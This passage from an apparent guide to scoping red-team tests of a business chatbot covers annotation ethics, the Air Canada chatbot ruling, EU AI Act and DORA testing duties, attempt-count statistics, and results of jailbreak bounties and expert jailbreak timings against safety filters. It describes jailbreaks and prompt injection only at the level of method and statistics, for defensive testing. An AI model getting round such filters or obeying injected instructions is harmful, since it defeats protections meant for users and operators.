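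The number of people needed depends on the question. A handful of users may be enough to find a confusing sentence, but estimating how often customers are misled takes many more. If none of 19 people misunderstands the warranty, the true rate among similar customers could still be about 15%, because at that rate a group of 19 would have no failures about one time in twenty (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05). With 100 people and no failures, the same calculation gives about 3%.

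### Who decides what counts as harm

Even trained annotators with written rules found it hard to recognise a failure in ARIA. Four of them made 964 judgments on the risk questions. They found a broken rule in 185, found none in 445 and could not tell in 111. In the other 223, an earlier answer meant they never reached the question. NIST also gives a smaller, calibrated set, with 49 broken rules and 218 dialogues or judgments without one.

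The share of broken rules among the clear answers is 29% in the first set and 18% in the second. The sets may contain different dialogues, so the calibration may not explain the difference. But a client who got only one of these percentages could not tell how much it depends on the judges. The dealer should therefore ask for the number of unclear cases as well as the number of failures.

For some harms, who judges the output matters as much as how the rule is worded. Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals judge the medical dialogues and fact-checkers judge those on matters of public interest. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group judged the result. Two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers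 kept all three.

This procedure keeps objections that a majority vote would discard. Weidinger and colleagues report that matched annotators were more sensitive to harm, and argue that the people an insult targets have a better claim to judge it. That argument is persuasive for hate speech but works less well for a statement about a warranty, because a customer can say what she understood but only the dealer's staff know whether the statement is true.

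It would be sensible to divide the work so that customers report what they believed and would do, a clerk checks these reports against the documents, and someone outside the sales department settles disputes. Legal definitions of harm limit what these people may decide. The dealer should involve customers before the criteria are final because, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues warn, organisations often consult affected people without giving them any say in the decision.

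### Consent, ethics review and the welfare of testers

The rules of engagement have to treat customers in a user study differently from hired testers. NIST's design requires approval from its research protections office before anyone enrols a participant. Weidinger and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee. A car dealer probably has no such committee, so the scope should name an outside reviewer, such as a university partner or a commercial review board, and allow time for its decision before the first session.

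Participants should know that they are in a test and that they can leave without giving a reason. They should also know what the testers record, who will read it and what happens to the transcripts afterwards. Schwartz and colleagues describe plans to anonymise and publish ARIA's dialogues, which a person who has just discussed her diet or debts may not expect.

Consent is harder to get when the test depends on surprise. If the dealer's clerks know which of the thirty answers are wrong, the test is worthless. The testers can tell them beforehand that some answers may contain errors, without saying which, and explain the rest afterward. A clerk may also feel unable to refuse a request from the boss. The scope should let clerks decline without the dealer learning who did, and keep individual scores out of personnel files.

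The people who carry out the attacks need protection too. In the DeepMind study, red teamers prompted a model to produce hate speech and stereotypes, and half of the attacks on a given group came from its own members. This matching improved the judgments, but it also exposed people to abuse aimed at their own group. The researchers let them rest or opt out during the task and paid them for time rather than results, in line with local living wages, so nobody earned more by rushing.

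The dealer's testers will mostly see milder material, but a test for insults or for replies to a customer in distress can still affect them. The scope can cap the hours per day that testers spend on such material and let them skip a task without losing pay. It should also name someone other than their supervisor they can talk to. If the team chooses annotators because they belong to a targeted group, it should tell them so before they accept the work.

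## Legal duties as part of the target, from an airline chatbot ruling to European law

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger who had relied on a wrong answer from its chatbot. The passenger had asked an ordinary question, and nobody had attacked the chatbot.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused, though an employee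 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of 670.88, so the tribunal seems to have made two ten-dollar errors.) Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case doesn't show how often language models make such mistakes. The tribunal held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

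### What the ruling adds to a scope

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that Moffatt lost money as a result. The tribunal found that all five were proven.

Testers can check directly whether a statement is untrue. They can study reliance by asking people what they would do after reading the answer, and calculate the loss from the price list. A lawyer needs to assess whether the company owed a duty and whether it took reasonable care, although test records may help answer the question of care.

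Air Canada's defences help set the failure criteria. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The dealer's testers should therefore fail a wrong answer about the warranty even if it links to the correct terms. Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the ruling leaves open whether a well-drafted term could have helped.

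A scope limited to attacks would probably have missed this fault. To find it, testers have to compare the chatbot's answers with the company's published rules, so the target has to include both. They should also look for the opposite error, where the chatbot denies customers something the rules give them. If the dealer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the warranty excludes her battery, she may pay for a new one and never complain, because she doesn't know she has lost anything.

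The ruling has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's comment, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Courts in other countries may reason differently. But the dealer needn't wait for a local precedent, because comparing the answers with the price list and the warranty takes little effort.

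### The client's role and the use of the system

If the dealer opened a showroom in Madrid and offered the chatbot there, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, would apply. The dealer's duties would depend on its role and on what the chatbot does.

Under the Act, a provider places an AI system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its own authority. A dealer that buys a finished chatbot is normally a deployer. If the dealer commissions a chatbot built on a rented model and runs it under its own name, it is probably the provider of that system, while the AI company is the provider of the model. A deployer can also become a provider later under Article 25, if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.

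High-risk is a legal category for systems in sensitive uses or regulated products. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A chatbot that answers questions about stock and books test drives is unlikely to qualify, but if the dealer adds a feature that assesses whether a customer can get a car loan, that feature probably would. The scope should then list the feature separately, because it carries stricter duties.

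Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider has to state the accuracy level, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's summary page, *Article 15*, lists corrupted training data, corrupted models, adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause errors) and breaches of confidentiality among the attacks to prevent. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but an injected instruction that reveals a loan file would breach confidentiality.

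*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The Act sets no number for "appropriate", so testers can't take a pass mark from it. The provider has to choose and justify a level, and testers can then measure whether the product reaches it. If the dealer's instructions claim 95% accuracy on loan decisions, the scope should specify which applicants and decisions that figure covers.

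Some duties apply to ordinary chatbots too. People generally have to be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Testers can check for this notice in a minute on each screen where a conversation can start. Providers and deployers also have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The approval exercise with thirty chatbot answers would therefore give the dealer more evidence about its clerks than this duty requires.

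### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through an amending law known as the Omnibus. The official version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared on 24 July, and the law entered into force three days later. The main dates for a scope are:

| Duty or ban | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's understanding of AI; the original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
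| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on certain systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

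The dealer's loan feature would come under the 2027 date. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), however, a high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. If the dealer launches the loan feature in 2026 and replaces its model in 2028, it will have to decide whether the replacement is a significant change. A test report listing the model, instructions and permissions would give the dealer a record of the earlier design.

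The Omnibus also affects what testers can ask for. When a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else first put on the market, the original provider must supply documents, disclose known limitations and, where relevant, give technical access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use. Suppliers of models and tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on technical access. These rules start with the other high-risk duties, so the dealer may not have a right to access before December 2027 and should put access for testers into its supplier contracts now.

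The Omnibus allows companies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect certain biases, but only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. Companies also may not pass the sensitive data to other parties, so an outside security firm would have trouble using real customer records to test for bias. Its testers should start with invented loan applicants who differ only in the characteristic under test.

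The new ban on sexual material is unusually close to a red-team failure criterion. It covers a system even if the maker didn't intend such output, provided that the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and that the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably. The lawmakers' explanatory text includes foreseeable ways around the safeguards, so a test that made only plain requests would be incomplete. But producing child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime, so the scope should exclude any attempt to generate it unless a lawyer has confirmed that the testers may make one.

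### Model makers and the Commission's powers

The makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have separate duties. They must give companies that build on a model information about its capabilities and limits, and the dealer's testers should read this before they start. If a model could cause large-scale harm, Article 55 also requires its maker to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The dealer doesn't take on these duties simply by renting such a model.

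Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine model makers that breach their duties. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. The Omnibus adds powers over finished systems. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, now has sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose model and application come from the same company or group. ChatGPT agent fits that description, since OpenAI made both parts. A national authority would generally supervise the dealer's chatbot, which is built on another company's model.

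The AI Office can inspect the premises of a company whose systems it oversees, and can order the company to provide access and explanations and to keep data and documents. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover if the company doesn't comply. A company that might face such an investigation should agree with its testers, before testing starts, on who will keep the logs and for how long.

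### Scope set by law in the tests of large financial firms

The Act leaves most details of testing to the company, but EU financial law is much more specific. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers likely to threaten the firm, based on current intelligence. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) specifies how these tests must be run.

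The rules bind firms that matter to the wider financial system, so they don't apply to a car dealer. These firms include systemically important banks, central securities depositories, central counterparties (firms that stand between buyers and sellers in a trade), the largest trading venues and some very large insurers. Payment institutions qualify if they handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the two previous years. After assessing a firm's risks, the authorities can exempt it even if it falls into one of these categories, or include it even if it doesn't. The regulation wasn't written for language models and applies to one only through the function that the model supports.

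Suppose staff at a large bank use a language-model assistant to help release blocked payments. Payments are a critical function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank or its services, so a test of that function could include the assistant. The bank's scope document must list all its critical or important functions and give a reason for each one left out of the test. For each function included, it names the supporting computer systems, any outside suppliers, the countries where the systems operate and the "flags", which are the objectives the testers will try to reach. A flag for the assistant could be releasing a dummy payment without the required second approval.

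The bank's management body and then the authority must approve the scope document. This makes it harder for the bank to leave out a function its managers know is weak. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's sample test, by contrast, the managers responsible for the system also rated the findings, with no outside approval.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| First project documents | Within 3 months of the authority's notice |
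| Scope document | Within 6 months of the same notice |
| Gathering threat intelligence | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Active attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers' report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Defenders' report and a joint replay of the attack | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Summary of findings and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's confirmation that both reports are complete |

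The testers attack live systems without telling the staff who defend them. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test and can suspend the attack if it threatens data or services. The European Commission accepts the danger of crashes and lost data for the sake of realism, but requires a risk assessment, insured testers and restoration work afterwards. The dealer could easily add a similar control team to its rules of engagement, but its destructive attacks still belong in staging.

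Twelve weeks is the minimum for the active attack alone, and the attack should last longer if the scope is wider or more firms are involved. The number of attempts testers can make against a language model in that time has to be calculated separately. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as information or access to an internal network, to help them reach the next stage. The final report has to list every leg-up. The dealer should require this too, since an attack that began with an employee's password shows less about what an outsider could do.

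The regulation requires at least three attack scenarios, and the intelligence report must include scenarios that affect availability, data integrity and confidentiality. These categories suit a theft or a forged payment but fit a chatbot's wrong advice badly. Testers could fail to reach any of their flags even though the bank's assistant misinforms honest customers every day. The regulation does not require a user study or a measured error rate, so a bank that wants to know about wrong answers needs a second test.

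The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, asks the makers of the most capable models to give evaluators adequate time, but there is no legal minimum like DORA's 12 weeks. SecureBio had 18 days between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report. The word "adequate" is too vague to determine whether that was enough, so a contract with evaluators needs to specify a number of days.

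The code gives outside evaluators more access than DORA gives its testers. It calls for them to get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning, though makers can avoid this for models comparable to ones already shown to be safe. DORA's testers start closer to a real attacker's position and get help only if they need it. The difference makes sense because the bank wants to know whether someone can break in unnoticed, while the model maker also has to know what its model could do if the safeguards failed.

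### From a legal duty to a testable statement

Testers can't directly test "reasonable care" or "an appropriate level of cybersecurity". Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide from a German research institute, turns the article's requirements into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the company has completed and recorded its robustness tests. Such a check is easy to answer, but it mainly confirms that the reports exist, so a product that failed every test could still get a yes.

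A better statement describes something testers can observe and includes what would count against it. For each duty, the client's lawyer should first identify whom it binds and when it takes effect. The testers then choose which behaviour to examine, what access to use, how many attempts to make and who will judge the result.

The duty in Moffatt could become this statement for the dealer's chatbot: "When testers ask about each of 40 published price and warranty rules ten times through the customer interface, no answer contradicts the rule." The testers would word the questions as customers do, and an employee from outside the sales department would check the 400 answers. A wrong answer would fail even if it included a link to the correct rule. Ten correct answers to one question would still be consistent with an error rate of about 26% on that question (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the dealer may want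 more repetitions for the rules that involve the most money.

For the loan feature, the duty to prevent breaches of confidentiality could be written as "A tester with one customer's login cannot obtain any part of another customer's dummy loan file during three days of attempts." The testers could use the chat, the upload page and requests sent directly to the search component. The system would fail if a tester succeeded even once, including if the search returned the other customer's file but the chatbot didn't show it. The statement covers only customers, so the dealer would need another for a dishonest clerk.

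If the chatbot passes both tests, the dealer has useful evidence but no proof that it complies with the law. The tests cover two duties and one version of the product over a few days, whereas Article 15 applies throughout a system's life. The duties for high-risk systems also include documents and procedures that testers can't examine by attacking the system. An authority or a court ultimately decides whether the level of security was appropriate.

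Official recognition has limits too. DORA's attestation, the certificate that the authority issues after a test, must name the functions in scope and, where relevant, those that the testers didn't test. The European Parliament and Council note that codes of practice don't create a presumption of conformity, so the authorities don't have to assume that a company following one complies, although model makers may rely on an approved code to show how they meet their duties. A security firm that offers the dealer a certificate of "AI Act compliance" after two weeks of attacks promises more than its test can support.

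A report can even weaken the client's legal position. If the dealer learns in March that its chatbot misstates the warranty and hasn't fixed the error by June, it may struggle to convince a court that it took reasonable care. The scope should therefore name the person who will correct wrong answers, set a deadline for corrections, and allow the testers to report serious errors on the day they find them.

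## Setting the length of a test, with evidence from jailbreak trials

The dealer's test for wrong warranty answers had a fixed number of questions, while the test for leaked loan files had three days. Both figures limit the length of a test, but in different units. A security firm that offers "two weeks of testing" leaves open how many hours anyone will work in that time and how many attacks they will try. The scope should set four limits separately:

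- calendar dates, between which the testers may act;
- tester hours, the human work that the dealer pays for;
- attempts, the number of prompts, conversations or uploads that the testers send to the target;
- validity, meaning how long, and for which versions, the dealer may rely on the result.

Except in the few sectors where the law sets a minimum, as EU financial law does, the parties have to choose these numbers themselves.

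A test's calendar length can differ greatly from the hours testers work. According to Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, OpenAI's outside experts tested GPT-4 over six months. The 50 experts each worked 10 to 40 hours, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. FAR.AI's two-week test of ChatGPT agent took 40 hours of work.

### How many attempts a test needs

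Suppose a request for an unauthorised discount works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers therefore see the discount at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure occurs with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of missing it in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must be 0.05 or less, so the testers need at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up.

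| Share of attempts that work | Chance of seeing it in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

A failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many attempts to find. If a tester can type 30 questions an hour, 59 attempts take about two hours and 2,995 take about a hundred. The dealer will need software to test for the rare failures, or a different method, such as reading the code that checks permissions.

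The same formula gives an upper limit on p when n attempts find nothing. The dealer can solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find how high p could be for a clean result still to happen 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It runs slightly high for small samples, giving 30% instead of 26% for ten clean answers.

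After 300 clean attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, though it may be zero. If customers ask the chatbot about prices 10,000 times a month, the test can't rule out a hundred unauthorised discounts a month. The result also applies only to the kind of question the testers asked, so 300 clean attempts with warranty questions don't show how the chatbot handles doctored uploads.

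### Where the formula stops working

The number of attempts can greatly change a jailbreak's measured success rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes an early AISI test of four language models, in which basic jailbreaks produced harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers ran the same attacks five times in a row. If the five tries were independent, a 90% success rate over five would mean only about 37% for one (1 − 0.1^(1/5)). Those models are long out of date, but a security firm could still choose whether to report the single-attempt or the five-attempt rate.

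The tries may not have been independent, though. Suppose 1% of prompts always work on the dealer's chatbot and the other 99% never do. Three hundred different prompts picked at random have a 95% chance of including one that works, but a single random prompt sent three hundred times has only a 1% chance of working. The scope should therefore give the number of different prompts and the number of repeats for each, not just the total number of tries.

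Attackers who learn are a bigger problem for the formula. Someone who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt raises p, so a hundred early failures don't predict the next hundred tries, and the rule of three gives no upper limit on his chance of success. Once he has a method that works, he can reuse it immediately and sell it to others.

The formula still works for honest customers, since one customer's question about a battery doesn't depend on what the previous customer asked. The dealer should buy a number of attempts to test for errors in ordinary use, but hours of skilled work make more sense for testing attacks. There is some evidence on how many hours attackers need.

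### Anthropic's two trials of 2025

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters, trained on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, that check the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. In February 2025 the company published the results of two trials, one closed and one public, in which outsiders looked for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), reports the closed trial, and a company post of the same title (Anthropic, 2025) reports the public one.

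| | Closed trial | Public trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Dates | About two months | Seven days |
| Estimated tester hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The number of hours testers spent on the closed trial is uncertain. Anthropic's post gives "over 3,000", while Sharma and colleagues estimate 4,720, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this estimate on usage logs and the testers' own reports, and warn that it may be too high. The dealer should ask its testers for timesheets, because even a developer with complete logs couldn't determine the hours to within a factor of two.

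Participants in the closed trial found no universal jailbreak, but they did get some answers past the filters. They sent in 113 reports, nine of which showed useful answers to more than six of the ten questions, at half the detail an unprotected model would give. More than thirty reports showed success on the easiest question. If the failure criterion had been one detailed answer instead of ten, the filters would have failed repeatedly in the same trial.

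The closed trial took thousands of hours of work, but it tested a prototype filter that no company would use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Anthropic later built a version that refused far less and tested it on automatically generated attacks, but the participants in the closed trial never attacked that version.

If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours would be compatible with a rate of up to one in about 1,570 hours. The public trial produced one in about 3,700 hours, so the two results are compatible, although the questions and rewards differed.

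But the rate in the public trial was far from constant. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day trial of the same filters would have recorded no such success. Four participants then answered all eight on the sixth and seventh days. If each of them had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. By then the participants had had time to learn, and Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day.

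Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could find out only by following the instructions. The company also left its filters unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix the weaknesses those users find. A real attacker would therefore probably need more than 3,700 hours, but nobody has measured how many more.

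### The successor trials of 2026

Anthropic's researchers later tested four versions of the filters with the same kind of bounty. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count a method as a high-risk find if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| Filter system | Attack queries | High-risk finds | Queries per find |
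|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Cheap filter first, better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The production version looks almost four times as strong as the previous generation, but testers made only one find against it. If the new filters had been no better than the old, the testers could have expected 3.7 finds in 198,000 queries, and by chance they would have made one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is likely, but the bounty didn't produce enough data to confirm it. A client who wanted a firm comparison would have had to pay for more testing of the production version.

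Participants in the bounty on the third system sent 569,000 queries without finding a single method that got it to answer all eight questions in detail. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. The contract should therefore specify the testers' names and experience, as well as how long they will spend.

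### How long experts need

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. For the later system, they had to develop a new attack, which took over seven hours. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested up to then.

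This comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects, so it shouldn't be read as a general trend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes the differences to how much effort companies put into defences, and found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

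The 2026 figures are for cyberattack jailbreaks and are still measured in hours. AISI took six hours to develop its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, and could not later confirm that the jailbreak had been fixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as cited by the security vendor Penligent, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

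These are among the world's most practised attackers, sometimes with access that outsiders don't get. AISI thinks a novice would take far longer, but a determined criminal can spend more than seven hours. If the dealer's testers spend 80 hours on the rented model and fail to break it, the testers' lack of skill is a more likely reason than the model's strength. The dealer's worries, such as discounts, are also not among the subjects that AI companies defend best.

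So the dealer would do better to assume that somebody can jailbreak the model. A few hours of testing are enough to show the managers a jailbreak. The rest of the time should go into finding out what a person with a jailbroken model could reach, such as other customers' files or the booking tool, because the dealer can protect those.

### Can automation cut weeks to hours?

A security firm may offer to do this much faster with software. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, claim that an AI agent can cut red teaming from weeks to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the agent. A tester describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses and runs the attacks, grades the answers and writes up the findings.

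Their evidence is one test of Llama Scout, a model from Meta. The agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 tries in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. This is impressive engineering, and setting up the same attacks by hand would plausibly take much longer. But no human team did the same job for comparison, so the claim of "weeks" is untested. Dheekonda and colleagues concede that they used a limited set of attacks, that a full assessment takes days in their experience, and that they haven't compared the agent's choices with an expert's. The target was a bare model, with no documents, customers or booking tool.

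The headline success rate of 85% matches 573 findings in 674 attacks, but 152 of those findings were of low severity. The same results list 401 full jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full and partial jailbreaks total 421, so unless some attacks produced several findings, the other 152 findings must come from attacks that the model refused. Even the 59.5% is a rate per attack rather than per try, and the agent made more than eleven tries per attack on average.

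Ofcom's 2024 paper helps to show which part of the work such an agent could save. Ofcom described a hypothetical social media company testing a new chatbot for content about eating disorders, and estimated that the test would need 12 people and 143 person-days.

| Phase | Person-days | Working days for the AI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 | 5 |
| Objectives and scope | 12 | 6 |
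| Scenarios | 21 | 7 |
| Running the attacks | 55 | 5 |
| Analysing the results | 30 | 10 |
| Writing the report | 15 | 5 |

In the example, a language model already turns the team's handwritten prompts into 10,000. Suppose an agent also did all of the last three phases at no cost. The company would save 100 person-days but still need 43 to decide what to test and for whom. Because the specialist works on every phase, the engagement would take at least 18 working days instead of 38, or about four weeks instead of eight.

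These numbers describe an invented company doing its first test, so they shouldn't be relied on heavily. Ofcom expects later tests to cost less. But the calculation understates the work of using the software, because people have to check its findings. At five minutes each, the 573 findings on Llama Scout would take about 48 hours to read, sixteen times as long as the run itself. One person Ofcom interviewed said reviewers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours.

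AI companies with far larger budgets also still rely on human experts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert humans and external testers as well as an automatic search for universal jailbreaks. The search took over 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of running one A100 chip (a common AI processor) for 80 years. For the dealer, automation is most useful where the formula requires thousands of attempts, and for repeating old tests after a change.

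### Freezing the version

All the arithmetic above assumes that the target stays the same. If the dealer's engineers change the filter after 150 clean attempts and the testers then make 150 more clean attempts, the rule of three supports a limit of 2% for each version. A limit of 1% would require 300 clean attempts on the same version.

Before the first attack, the parties should therefore record the staging copy's model version, standing instructions, index contents, filter settings and tool permissions, and leave them unchanged until the testers finish. The freeze shouldn't apply to the live chatbot. If the testers find on the second day that customers can read each other's finance files, the dealer has to repair the live system that day, and the report can list the repair and its date.

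A rented model is harder to freeze because the AI company may update it without asking. The dealer should use a fixed version if the company sells one. Otherwise, the testers can send the same twenty questions every morning, at almost no cost, and look for a sudden change in the answers. This won't catch a small update.

### Retesting after a repair

Checking a repair takes more than one attempt. If an attack used to work 5% of the time, a single retest would fail 95% of the time even if the repair did nothing. The testers need 59 failed attempts in a row before they can be reasonably confident that the rate has fallen, or 299 if the attack used to work 1% of the time. The time reserved for retesting has to cover those attempts. Ofcom cites a study in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, retested two chatbots five months after their makers had reportedly strengthened the safeguards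 and found that the chatbots produced false stories as readily as before.

Repeating old attacks isn't enough either, because a filter can be trained to block one wording and still miss another. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The dealer could split a retest the same way, with software rerunning the known attacks and a person spending a day or two on new ones.

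### Which changes void a result

Ofcom advises a new assessment after every major development, which leaves the client to decide what counts as major. A car dealer that changes its price list every week can't commission a test each time, so the scope should list beforehand which test results each kind of change invalidates.

| Change to the chatbot | Results that no longer hold | Minimum retest |
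|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything that depends on what the model writes | All known attacks, all error rates and some fresh expert hours |
| New standing instructions | Error rates, refusals and attempts to override the instructions | Known attacks and a sample of ordinary questions |
| New prices or warranty terms | Accuracy on the rules that changed | Questions about those rules |
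| New source of documents | Clean results on planted instructions | The whole route from upload to answer |
| New tool or wider permission | Conclusions about what an attacker could reach | New attack scenarios and expert hours |
| Looser or different filter | Clean results that relied on the filter | Attacks that the old filter stopped |

Some results remain valid even when the model changes. If the testers sent requests directly to the permission check behind the booking tool, the test didn't involve a model, so its result holds until somebody changes the check.

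A client can also apply a result to a similar version if it gives a reason for doing so. OpenAI generally treats its safety results for GPT-5.5 as good evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model in a setting that uses more computing power per answer. But it tests the Pro version separately where it thinks the setting could change the risk. The dealer might likewise accept the old results, except those from the study of what customers see on screen, when it moves the chatbot to a new page of its website.

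Finally, results on attacks should expire even if the system doesn't change. The ten-minute jailbreak in AISI's comparison relied on a weakness that was already public, and more methods keep becoming public. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues for extensive testing both before and after release. One of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that anyone can look up. No study shows how quickly a clean result becomes outdated. Six months seems a reasonable limit for the dealer's results on attacks, or less if the chatbot gets access to loan files. The error rate on warranty questions can stand until the model, the instructions or the warranty changes.

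## What AI companies exclude in their bug bounty rules

Besides the length of a test, the dealer and its testers have to agree on what the testers will not attack. Most red-team contracts are private, so the easiest exclusions to study are in the public rules of bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the top sum is for exceptional critical findings. Bounty hunters choose where to look and earn nothing if they find nothing, whereas the dealer pays its testers for their time. But bounty rules, like a red-team contract, have to define the target, the permitted methods and what counts as a failure.

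### What the four companies accept

As of November 2025, OpenAI's public security bounty excluded reports about the content of prompts and answers unless they had a verifiable effect on the security of a service. In March 2026, OpenAI added a public safety bounty for abuse that doesn't qualify as a conventional security vulnerability, such as an attacker's text that hijacks a user's agent (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

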